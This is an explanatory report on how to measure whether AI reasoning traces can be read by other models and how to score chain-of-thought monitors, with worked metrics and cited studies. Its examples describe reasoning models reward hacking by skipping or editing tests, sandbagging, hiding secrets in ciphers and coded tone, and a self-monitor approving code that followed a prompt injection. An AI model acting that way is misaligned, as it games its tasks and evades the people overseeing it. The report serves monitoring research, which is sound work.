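An evaluator who only wants to compare models can use an imperfect reader if another reader would rank the models in the same order. Roytburg and colleagues ranked twelve models by transfer utility, which measures how much their unfinished traces help a weaker reader. The rankings from two readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, had an average correlation of 0.90 (0.80 on MATH, 0.96 on GPQA and 0.93 on the LSAT). Twelve models is a small sample, and the 95% interval for MATH runs from 0.41 to 0.92.

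Stronger readers broadly agreed too. The table compares them with Phi-3-Mini on the same problems. The "lead" is the percentage of problems the reader solved without a trace minus the average for the two weak readers, in percentage points. The "spread" is the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

| Reader | Test | Lead | Correlation with Phi-3-Mini | Spread | Phi-3-Mini's spread |
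|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH | 5 | 0.83 | 25 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 53 | 0.92 | 23 | 26 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | MATH | 64 | 0.74 | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPQA | 12 | 0.81 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | 28 | 0.81 | 18 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LSAT | 13 | 0.93 | 14 | 17 |

The choice of reader had little effect on how the models ranked. Llama-3.3-70B could solve most of the MATH problems by itself, yet it produced much the same ranking as Phi-3-Mini. The main drawback of a strong reader is that scores cluster near the top, which makes the models harder to tell apart.

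Agreement among readers doesn't prove the ranking is right, since they may share a bias. For example, all of them saw more text from models that write long traces.

The agreement can also disappear when the task changes. Roytburg and colleagues report how well each reader found planted mistakes in MATH traces, broken down by the model that wrote the trace. The models can be ranked by F1, a score that combines the share of wrong traces the reader caught with the share of its flagged traces that were wrong. The F1 rankings from Phi-3-Mini and OLMo have a correlation of 0.96, but those from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B have a correlation of −0.71, so Llama's order is nearly the reverse. The correlation between Phi-3-Mini and Llama was 0.80 when the task was to continue the reasoning. Llama had failed the competence check for finding mistakes, so averaging all three readers would have added noise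 to the result. It is better to drop any reader that fails on the controls.

### How weak can a monitor be?

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) provides the best-known early evidence that a weak model can monitor a stronger one. In the study, GPT-4o monitored an OpenAI reasoning model during its training. OpenAI's o3-mini was stronger than GPT-4o but weaker than the reasoning model.

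That model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests. It found two ways to cheat on almost every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that skipped the tests. A simple text search could find both tricks, so the researchers could label cheating without relying on the trace. The table gives the share of cases that each monitor caught.

| Monitor | What it saw | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both |
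|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Actions and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions and trace | 17% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-4o gained 35 of a possible 40 points from reading the trace. But GPT-4o-mini caught far less with the trace than GPT-4o did without it, so the choice of reader mattered more than the trace.

Baker and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini often failed to give a verdict at all, despite clear instructions, and they suspect that long prompts were part of the problem. Its results therefore don't show that the traces were too hard for it to follow. GPT-4o's few misses may not have been failures of reading either. In both published examples, it identified the trick but excused it, once on the grounds that the skipped tests covered only optional features.

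The traces were also unusually easy to judge. In one, the model wrote "Let's hack", which a monitor needs little skill to understand. The experiment showed that a weaker monitor can catch misbehaviour that a stronger model describes openly, but not how large the strength gap could become or what would happen if traces became terser.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) provides some evidence on terse traces. The study gave readers of varying strength several models' reasoning on 80 competition maths problems, with the final answer removed, and required them to answer without reasoning of their own. Every reader could use the reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with little loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was much more compact, and only the strong readers came close to matching Astra's accuracy. Weaker readers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, fell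 further short, though they still did much better than they did unaided.

Some of the weaker readers' mistakes were surprising. Astra's reasoning explicitly stated the correct answer on 73 of the 80 problems, and the readers still missed it on some of these:

| Reader | Wrong answers | Wrong although the trace stated the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 16 | 11 |
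| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 | 11 |

Haiku therefore missed about a fifth of the answers that appeared in the text it read. In one probability problem, Astra's notes are a few clipped phrases that end with 24/60 = 2/5. Haiku answered 2/5, but GPT-5.4 Nano answered 2/3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 4/7. Answer leakage, which inflates many other scores, doesn't guarantee a high score when the reader is weak and the text is cryptic.

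This looks like model B's curve in the invented panel, but compactness may not be the cause. Luo and colleagues point out that the traces also differed in content, style and correctness, and that the text they used may not match Astra's ordinary reasoning. They suggest writing out the missing steps to see whether the weak readers improve while the strong ones stay the same. Researchers would have to check the expanded trace, though, because the model that writes it could solve the problem itself and add its own reasoning.

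### Testing for a private code

A trace that no other model can use may be meaningless, or it may be in a code that only the model that wrote it can use. An evaluator can test for such a code by having several models read one another's traces as well as their own. If every trace improves every model's predictions by an amount in line with that model's strength, the models share a language. If models A and B can each read their own traces but not each other's, they do not share a language.

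In practice, the evaluator has to separate a private code from ordinary differences in how clearly models write and how well they read. Write G(A, B) for the gain that reader B gets from A's traces. Then

own-trace advantage = [G(A, A) + G(B, B) − G(A, B) − G(B, A)] / 2

Suppose A is the stronger reader and the clearer writer. A gains 50 points from its own traces and 40 from B's, while B gains 30 from A's and 20 from its own. The advantage is (50 + 20 − 30 − 40) / 2 = 0, which gives no evidence of a code. If each model instead gained 50 from its own traces and 5 from the other's, the advantage would be 45 points. The formula also works on raw scores because each reader's no-trace baseline cancels out.

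Pal and colleagues collected the data for such a test while studying whether explanations carry over between models. Five models answered 100 medical calculation questions using one another's traces with the stated answers removed. The table gives the percentage each reader got right.

| Trace written by | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
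| No trace | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

Across the ten pairs of models, the own-trace advantage ranges from −6 to +3.5 points and averages about −0.6. Nemotron did better with any other model's traces than with its own. These results show no sign of a private code, although 100 questions are too few to rule out a small effect.

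In the table, GPT-OSS's score fell from 45% without a trace to 24% with Nemotron's traces, probably because it read them well enough to repeat Nemotron's mistakes. A failure to read the traces could also lower the score, which is another reason to score readers against the writer's own answer.

Anwar and colleagues tested how a real code appears in such a grid. They define a gap as 1 minus the outside reader's gain divided by the writer's gain. It is 0 when the outside reader gains as much as the writer, and 1 when the outside reader gains nothing. They trained one model to track coin flips in plain words, a second to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third to use a larger code that also included "East" and "West".

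The gap was 0.92 when the plain model read the large code and 0.70 when it read the small code. It was only 0.29 when the small-code model read the large code, because that model already knew half of the words. The gap almost vanished when the large-code model read the small code, from which it gained 48 points, compared with 50 for the code's writer. One model may therefore be able to read another's code but not the reverse, so an evaluator should look at each cell of the grid as well as the average advantage.

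A gap near zero doesn't rule out a code that a person might overlook. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality, but wrote negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. It then used the tone to decide who got a loan. An untrained version of the same model could predict the decisions from the summaries equally well, so there was no gap. Cross-reading finds codes that some models can't read, so it would miss one that every model on the panel understands, even if a person might not notice it.

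### Readers from the same family

Models with a common origin may read one another unusually well. When Roytburg and colleagues replaced Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, transfer scores on MATH rose by 33 points for the four writers built on Qwen models and by 24 for the other eight. The Qwen writers rose an average of two places in the MATH ranking, but only one place on GPQA and half a place on the LSAT.

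*CoT-X* (2025) reports the same tendency across eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, tested on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Pairs from the same family did best, and Qwen readers used DeepSeek traces better than DeepSeek readers used Qwen traces. But a Qwen model had first compressed all the traces, so the readers didn't get the writers' original wording. The Qwen models were also generally better at the exam, which may explain why they made better readers. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), traces also carried over better within a family, but partial traces from GPT-OSS-20B still helped the tiny Qwen3-0.6B solve new problems.

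A reader from the same model family as the writer can make a trace look more legible than it is to other readers. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and hide a secret in the text. Readers based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the secret than readers based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them decode the text, but they also mention that the newer models may have stricter guardrails. A panel should include readers from at least two families other than the writer's.

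A model that monitors itself may also be too lenient, even if it understands the trace perfectly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judged actions less strictly when the prompt presented the actions as their own, especially when the models had just generated them. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in the material the model was working on). The effect was weaker for actions that came from other models or from people, so testing a self-monitor on a fixed set of such examples could make it look better than it is.

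### Prompts and reasoning effort

A reader's strength also depends on how the evaluator runs it, so the same model can count as two different readers. Roytburg and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the same 151 MATH problems with its reasoning mode on and off. When no trace was provided, its lead over the weak readers was 64 points with the mode on and 47 points with it off.

A reader can sometimes make sense of an unreadable trace by thinking for longer. Anwar and colleagues forced readers to keep thinking about the "Sun" and "Moon" traces, and the gap shrank as the token budget grew. The readers increasingly inferred explicitly that "Sun" meant heads. Whether that should count as legibility depends on the use, since an investigator studying a single incident can spend much longer on a trace than a monitor that checks millions. The reader needs the same budget for the no-trace baseline, or the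 evaluator will attribute the benefit of the extra thinking to the trace.

Prompts matter most for weak readers, as GPT-4o-mini's missing verdicts suggest. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B needed a second prompt to produce an answer in 98.5% of its attempts on GPQA, compared with 19.5% for Phi-3-Mini. Even after that prompt, Phi-3-Mini gave no usable answer in 14.8% of its attempts on the LSAT. Leaving those attempts out barely changed the ranking of the models, but an evaluator should count them separately, because a reader may understand the reasoning and still fail to answer in the right format. It also makes sense to choose the prompt using the control traces, before seeing how the models under test perform.

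### Why the reader must stay the same

An evaluator who tracks legibility over time has to keep the reader fixed, because a better reader can raise the score even when the traces have become less legible. Suppose last year's reader scores 70% on last year's traces and 60% on this year's, while this year's reader scores 85% and 75%. Legibility has fallen by ten points whichever reader is used. An evaluator who switched readers between years would compare 70% with 75% and conclude that legibility had improved.

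In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues kept the monitor fixed while a less advanced model learned to cheat by editing its tests. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the model's traces, and the share of cheating it caught rose to nearly 100% as training went on. Since the monitor hadn't changed, the improvement had to come from the traces, in which the model's intention to cheat became more and more explicit.

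Freezing the reader means keeping the same model version, prompt, sampling settings and token budget. A model with public weights is safer, because a company can update or withdraw a model it offers only as a service. If the reader has to change, the evaluator can run both the old and new readers on both the old and new traces, as in the example, to see how much of any difference comes from the reader.

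A frozen reader will eventually fall so far behind new models that it scores low on everything. A panel that starts with some readers stronger than the evaluator currently needs will last longer. Developers will also want to test the best monitor they have, since that is the one they would use, but they should report its score separately from the frozen panel's.

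## Scoring a monitor: detection rate, false alarms and combined scores

The percentage of labelled traces that a monitor judges correctly is rarely enough as a score, because the monitor's two kinds of error have very different consequences. A miss lets misbehaviour through, while a false alarm takes up the time of whoever has to check it.

Suppose monitor A catches 60% of bad traces and flags 1% of innocent ones, while monitor B catches 80% and flags 20%. A company runs both on a million traces, of which 100 are bad. A catches 60 of the bad traces and raises 9,999 false alarms, while B catches 80 and raises 199,980.

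| Score | Question it answers | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | What share of bad traces does the monitor flag? | 60% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | What share of innocent traces does it flag? | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy | What share of all its verdicts are right? | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Precision | What share of its flags are right? | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| AUROC | How often does it rank a random bad trace above a random innocent one? | 0.795 | 0.80 |
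| g-mean² | Does it do well on both bad and innocent traces? | 0.594 | 0.64 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these scores when misbehaviour is rare. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the million traces correctly, a higher accuracy than A's or B's. Accuracy also changes with the proportion of bad traces. On a test set of 100 bad and 100 innocent traces, A's accuracy would be 79.5% and B's 80%.

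B has the higher g-mean², but its 20 extra catches come with 189,981 extra false alarms, or about 9,500 per catch. If a person needs one minute to check each flag, A's flags take about 168 hours and B's take 3,334. B could still be the better choice if a single miss would be disastrous, or if a second monitor could dismiss most of the false alarms with little effort. The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common misbehaviour is, and g-mean² includes neither. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so readers can weigh them for themselves.

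### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A and B could be the same monitor with different thresholds. Many monitors give each trace a score, such as a probability of misbehaviour, and the evaluator picks a threshold above which a trace counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bad traces but also produces more false alarms. To compare two monitors, the evaluator can set both to the same false-positive rate and see which has the higher detection rate. If B caught only 50% of bad traces when its threshold was raised to flag just 1% of innocent ones, A would be the better monitor at that false-positive rate.

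The false-positive rate should reflect how many flags people can check. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a dataset of AI agents' work on software and research tasks, labelled for behaviour such as sandbagging and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating on the task). METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Among the million traces, the same rate would produce 49,995 false alarms, so a threshold that suits an evaluation may be useless for monitoring all of a company's traffic.

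Precision on a test set can hide this problem. Of the 2,690 runs in MALT that people reviewed, 62% contained some labelled behaviour. On a set with that mix, if a monitor caught 87% of such runs at a 5% false-positive rate, about 97% of its flags would be correct. Among the million traces, about one flag in 576 would be correct. METR warns that the share of bad runs in its dataset does not indicate how common the behaviour is, so precision has to be calculated with a separate estimate of the base rate.

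Some monitors give the evaluator few thresholds to choose from. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10, and most rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. If a monitor gives 10 to 3% of innocent traces and 0 to the rest, the evaluator can set a false alarm rate of 3% or 100%, but not 5%.

### AUROC

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three bad traces score 9, 7 and 4, and four innocent ones score 8, 3, 2 and 1. The bad trace has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

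AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks traces without requiring a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. A monitor that scores 1% of innocent traces above every bad trace and the other 99% below every bad trace has an AUROC of 0.99, yet it catches nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. METR's best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, but those figures aren't enough to work out the 87% and 78%.

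For a monitor that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate (the share of innocent traces it does not flag). The AUROC figures for A and B in the table are calculated this way, so they provide no information beyond those two rates.

A ranking score such as AUROC is most useful when the monitor's threshold is bad. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 unfinished traces by the model Qwen3-32B and asked whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The correct answer was yes for half of the traces, but the yes-or-no monitors answered yes for 97% to 100% of them. Such a monitor can't have a g-mean² above 0.06, even if all its no answers are right. Monitors that gave a confidence score instead had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62, so they got a little information from the traces.

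### g-mean²

In its simplest form,

g-mean² = detection rate × true-negative rate

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of this product. The product is 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594 for A and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 for B. It is 0 for a monitor that flags everything, because the true-negative rate is 0, and for one that flags nothing, because the detection rate is 0.

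A monitor that flags traces at random can't score above 0.25. If it flags a share p of all traces, it catches p of the bad ones and leaves alone 1 − p of the innocent ones, so it scores p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.25, when p is one half. Ivanova and colleagues therefore shade everything below 0.25 on their charts as below chance, but this is too strict. A monitor that catches 20% of bad traces with no false alarms scores only 0.20, yet random flagging that caught as many would also flag about 20% of innocent traces. It is safer to say that a monitor beats chance if its detection rate is higher than its false-positive rate.

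Ivanova and colleagues chose g-mean² over F1, a more traditional score that combines the detection rate with precision, because F1 doesn't count the innocent traces that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. F1 also depends on the proportion of bad traces. With 100 bad and 100 innocent traces, A's F1 is 0.75 and B's is 0.80, but among the million traces, A's is 0.012 and B's is 0.0008, so the order reverses. Each monitor's g-mean² is the same in both cases, which helps when test sets have different proportions of bad traces.

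However, g-mean² barely changes when a low false-positive rate falls even lower. Suppose an improved version of A flagged 0.01% of innocent traces instead of 1%. It would raise about 100 false alarms in the million traces instead of 9,999, but its g-mean² would rise only from 0.594 to 0.600.

### One name, three formulas

Researchers calculate g-mean² in different ways. Ivanova and colleagues multiply the detection rate by the true-negative rate, as does *OwlSight* (2026), which trains monitors to read reasoning traces. For influence tests, the formula uses the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one for innocent cases with the hint and one for those without it, so that a monitor can't score well by getting only the easy cases right. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also divide the detection rate by the attributable fraction, which is the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint must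 have caused.

Suppose a monitor flags 40% of hinted answers, the attributable fraction is 0.5, and the true-negative rates are 80% with the hint and 98% without it.

| Version | Calculation | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Simple product, innocent cases without the hint | 0.40 × 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Two true-negative rates | 0.40 × √(0.80 × 0.98) | 0.35 |
| Two true-negative rates and an adjusted detection rate | 0.80 × √(0.80 × 0.98) | 0.71 |

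On the adjusted version, random flagging can exceed its usual limit of 0.25. If the attributable fraction is 0.2, a monitor that flags 20% of all traces at random gets a perfect adjusted detection rate (0.2 / 0.2) and a true-negative rate of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. With an attributable fraction of 0.5, random flagging can score 0.5. An adjusted g-mean² of 0.7 may therefore be impressive when the hint is strong but worse than random flagging when it is weak. Evaluators using this version should calculate the random-flagging score on the same questions.

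Conventions also differ when a test lacks either bad or innocent cases. Lewis-Lim and colleagues count a missing true-negative rate as 1, so the other rate determines the result. *OwlSight* gives no g-mean² for a group of traces that are all bad or all innocent.

Averaging g-mean² across tasks can also give a different score from pooling the traces first. A monitor that flags everything on one task and nothing on another scores 0 on each, so its average is 0. If an evaluator instead pools equal numbers of traces from both tasks, the detection and false-alarm rates are both 50% and the score is 0.25.

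Publishing the separate rates solves most of these problems, because readers can then apply a different formula. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, publishes them for one of its tests. The true-negative rates were at or close to 1 for every model, so the differences in g-mean² came almost entirely from the detection rates.

### Calibrating the threshold

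Choosing a threshold on the same traces used to score the monitor makes the monitor look better than it is, because the threshold will fit chance features of that sample. Evaluators usually avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of traces and scoring the monitor with that threshold on another.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, give a clear example. They test whether a monitor can tell that a model is doing a secret second job alongside its official one:

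1. They run the model on official jobs alone, so that every trace is innocent.
2. They set the monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of these traces.
3. They run the monitor at that threshold on a separate set of innocent traces and report the true-negative rate from this second set.

The true-negative rate on the first set would be 95% by construction, so it would be uninformative. If the rate on the second set is, for example, 88%, the threshold hasn't carried over well. When the threshold does carry over, g-mean² is about 0.95 times the detection rate, so the combined score adds very little to the detection rate alone.

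Yong and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model they test, so every model gets about the same rate of false alarms. This is fair to a model whose innocent traces tend to look suspicious. But a company that has just released a new model may still be using the threshold it set for the old one. It can find out how its monitor would do in that case by keeping the old threshold and measuring how the detection and false alarm rates change.

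The rule for choosing a threshold also matters. *OwlSight* picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate, and uses it for every category of test. Ivanova and colleagues tune some of their methods for the highest g-mean². If A and B were two settings of one monitor, both rules would select B, which has the higher balanced accuracy (0.80 against 0.795) and the higher g-mean² (0.64 against 0.594), but a 5% cap on the false-positive rate would exclude it.

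The threshold for flagging a run can be far from what one would guess. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the threshold for one pairing of monitor and agent was a stated probability of 0.12. A threshold tuned on one subject can also be unsuitable for another. Ivanova and colleagues tested a confidence-scoring monitor on a set of maths puzzles. It predicted that Qwen was about to stop in 76% of them when its threshold was tuned on maths puzzles, and in 93% when the threshold was tuned on chemistry questions. The innocent traces an evaluator uses for calibration should therefore come from the same kind of work as the traces the monitor will read.

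### How far to trust the numbers

Most of these tests contain few bad traces. If A caught 30 of 50 bad traces and B caught 40 of 50, the 95% intervals for their detection rates would be about 46% to 72% for A and 67% to 89% for B. Even if we knew the false-positive rates exactly, A's g-mean² could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.72 and B's from 0.54 to 0.71. B's lead of 0.046 is far too small to show that it is the better monitor.

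When both monitors read the same 50 traces, the evaluator can learn more from the traces where they disagree. Suppose B caught 12 that A missed, and A caught 2 that B missed. If the monitors were equally good at detection, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 77 tests. With a split of 20 to 10, B would still be ten catches ahead, but a split at least that uneven would happen about once in ten tests.

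False-positive rates are hard to estimate precisely from small samples. If an evaluator sets a monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 100 innocent traces, the threshold depends on the score of a single odd trace. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%, or between 1,800 and 54,000 false alarms per million innocent traces. If the monitor flags ten of 1,000 innocent traces, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%. To show that a monitor would raise no more than about 100 false alarms per million, an evaluator would need about 30,000 innocent traces, none of them flagged. Few published tests use anywhere near that many, although a company monitoring all its traffic might need a rate that low.

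METR had 120 innocent runs, so its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate depended on about six of them. It estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the original data and recalculating the result. The intervals were up to about 10 percentage points wide when METR held the threshold fixed, but some grew to about 50 points when it recalculated the threshold for each sample. METR chose 5% partly because a lower rate would have required many more innocent runs.

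Resampling individual traces can also understate the uncertainty, because traces from the same question tend to be similar. Fifty bad traces from five questions contain less information than fifty from fifty questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a form of bootstrapping that accounts for the grouping by question. METR notes that its method doesn't directly account for the uncertainty from its choice of side tasks, of which it had only nine.

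### When the score changes the finding

The choice of score affected the results of Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They examined whether monitors do better in typical tests, where the prompt tells a model to hide something, than in ordinary use, where a stray detail may sway a model that hasn't been told to hide anything.

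Each prompt had two versions. In one pair, the first version has a user choosing between two email services mention in passing that Gmail's owner lobbies against open-source projects. In the second, the user says they have chosen the rival service for that reason, and asks the model to justify the choice on practical grounds and keep the lobbying out of its reasoning. Seven models did four kinds of task: choosing between two options, rating something out of ten, answering hard multiple-choice questions and writing code. The nudge in the multiple-choice task was a set of worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. A GPT-5 monitor, which was told what nudge to look for, judged whether each trace showed the nudge's influence.

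The detection rate here is the share of changed answers that the monitor attributed to the nudge. The table also shows how often the monitor correctly found no influence when the nudge was present but the answer didn't change. Each cell gives the figure for the passing remark (or the unexplained pattern in the multiple-choice task), then the figure for the instruction.

| Task | Detection rate | True-negative rate with the nudge | g-mean² |
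|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 16.2% → 62.3% | 97.1% → 61.3% | 0.159 → 0.487 |
| Ratings | 57.4% → 68.5% | 71.9% → 52.6% | 0.486 → 0.496 |
| Multiple choice | 18.7% → 60.3% | 91.2% → 74.7% | 0.177 → 0.516 |
| Coding | 93.3% → 94.3% | 77.8% → 0 of 15 cases | 0.811 → not reported |

On the first three tasks, detection rises by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points when the prompt contains a hidden instruction instead of a passing remark, but g-mean² rises by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. Hidden instructions are therefore easier to catch on all three tasks if judged by detection, but there is almost no difference on ratings if judged by g-mean².

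The scores diverge because the monitor raises more false alarms when the prompt contains an instruction. Many of these count as false only because the label is "innocent" whenever the answer didn't change, and a model that ignores an instruction may still discuss it in its trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland designed the monitor to count such traces as showing influence, so the monitor and the labels measure slightly different things. The same was true in OpenAI's tests, where the monitor flagged hacks that a model had tried and then reversed. The detection rate is the better guide to whether a trace reveals what changed an answer, but g-mean² is better for someone who would act on each flag as proof that the answer had changed, because false alarms matter for that use.

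The coding result depends on very few cases. Models followed the instruction about 99% of the time, which left only 15 unchanged answers, and the monitor flagged all of them. That would make g-mean² zero, so Duzan and Cooper Stickland give no score. They mention that borrowing the true-negative rate from the other version of the prompt would give 0.82. This looks too generous, because their own 95% interval for the true-negative rate on coding runs from 0 to 20.4%, and even the top of that range would give only about 0.42.

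The gap on the first and third tasks is large by either score, and it persisted with other monitors. Duzan and Cooper Stickland had two other models judge the same traces and tried two different prompts with GPT-5. Even when they counted a case as detected if any of the five monitors caught it, detection on the two-option task was 27% for passing remarks and 88% for instructions. Results on coding varied more with the monitor. A prompt that made GPT-5 quote its evidence before deciding cut detection of instructions from 94% to 44% and of passing remarks from 93% to 79%, so passing remarks were detected more often than instructions. These comparisons cover only detection, and combining five monitors would also combine their false alarms.

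A check against human judgement also suggests that the gap may be overstated. A person labelled 120 traces without seeing the monitor's verdicts and agreed with it on 88%. The person disagreed with only 4 of the monitor's 80 misses, but with 10 of its 40 detections. If the same error rates held for every task and both kinds of prompt, a 46-point gap would shrink to about 32 points, though this is only a rough correction.

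Averages across models can also be misleading. The 18.7% on multiple choice comes largely from one model, Grok 3 Mini, whose traces revealed the pattern in 75% of cases. The other six models averaged 5%.

In one further experiment, telling models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and convenience cut detection of passing remarks on the two-option task from 16% to 5%, yet the remarks swayed the models almost as often as before. In another, models had to trace a chain of company ownership to find out which option the damaging fact applied to. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the nudges suited to this treatment. This is consistent with the argument that necessary reasoning is easier to monitor, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed answers.

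### What to report

Another team can repeat a test, or recalculate it with a different score, if the report includes:

- the number of bad and innocent traces and how many of each the monitor flagged, separately for each task and each model
- how the evaluators decided which traces were bad, and which kinds of innocent case they included
- the monitor's exact version, prompt and settings, and what it saw besides the trace
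- the threshold, the rule for choosing it, and the number and source of the traces used to set it
- the formula for any combined score, with the order of averaging and the treatment of missing rates
- how the evaluators calculated the intervals, and whether they resampled questions and recalculated the threshold
- the number of traces on which the monitor gave no verdict, and how the evaluators counted them

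Some of METR's transcripts were too long for its weaker monitors, and METR recorded a probability of zero in those cases. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the failures were on transcripts that included the reasoning trace, so showing a monitor the trace could lower its score just by making the text too long.

Where possible, evaluators should also release the monitor's score for every trace so that others can find mistakes. METR first reported that its monitors caught GPT-5 92% of the time with its reasoning visible and 39% with it hidden. It corrected these figures to 88% and 30%, and six months later to 80% and 52%. The benefit of seeing the reasoning went from 53 percentage points to 58 and then to 28.

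A good summary of monitor A's results would be short: "The monitor flagged 30 of 50 bad traces (60%, 95% interval 46–72%) and 10 of 1,000 innocent traces (1.0%, 95% interval 0.5–1.8%). We set the threshold at 0.83 on a separate set of 1,000 innocent traces from the same tasks. Three of the bad traces were too long for the monitor, and we counted them as misses."

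## Comparing models and training checkpoints

A developer who has scored one model will usually want to know whether the next one's reasoning is easier or harder to read, and when in training any change began. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can run the same test on each. The reader, its settings and the questions have to stay the same throughout. Developers need to test several checkpoints to see a trend, because a score that rises and then falls back will look unchanged if they test only the first and last.

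Even with everything else fixed, the average score can fall just because the traces get shorter.

### Matching traces by length

Suppose a reader scores 0.9 on long traces and 0.4 on short ones. At an early checkpoint, 80% of the model's traces are long, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. At a later checkpoint, only 40% are long, so the average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. The average drops by 0.20 even though the reader's scores on long and short traces haven't changed.

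An evaluator can separate the two kinds of change by sorting traces into length bands. Write w₁ and w₂ for the share of traces in a band at the earlier and later checkpoints, and s₁ and s₂ for the reader's scores in that band. Then

change in average = Σ (w₂ − w₁) · (s₁ + s₂)/2 + Σ (s₂ − s₁) · (w₁ + w₂)/2

where both sums run over all the bands. The first sum is the change due to the mix of lengths, and the second is the change that remains at equal length. In the example they are −0.20 and 0. If the score on long traces had also fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, the later average would be 0.56. The drop of 0.24 would then split into 0.18 from the mix of lengths and 0.06 from long traces becoming harder to read.

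The formula works for a detection rate or a true-negative rate, but not directly for g-mean², because multiplying two averages doesn't give the average of the products. Each band also needs enough traces from both checkpoints. Empty traces should have their own band, since they contain nothing for a reader to follow.

A drop that disappears at equal length still matters, because a monitor in real use reads whatever the model writes, and in the example it does much worse than before. Matching by length can also mislead if a stronger model writes long traces only for problems that a weaker one can't solve, because traces of equal length then come from problems of unequal difficulty. Evaluators can reduce this mismatch by giving both models the same tasks and varying how much each model reasons.

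### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in this way. It ran both models at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, and plotted g-mean² against length. These tests put no pressure on the models to evade the monitor.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
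| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths, including the very longest |

Monitors generally did better with longer traces, and those that could read the trace did much better than those that saw only actions. At the same effort setting, Astra writes much shorter traces than Sol and more often writes almost nothing, so at medium effort it scored lower on nearly every test. For someone who monitors both models at medium effort, this comparison is more relevant than one at equal trace length, because users choose the effort setting and not the length.

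OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to these short traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. The results for individual tests partly support this explanation.

| Test | Gap at equal length | Explanation given by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | None among short traces that aren't empty; largely closed among long ones | Short and empty traces |
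| SHADE-Arena | Small among short traces; largely closed among long ones | Short and empty traces |
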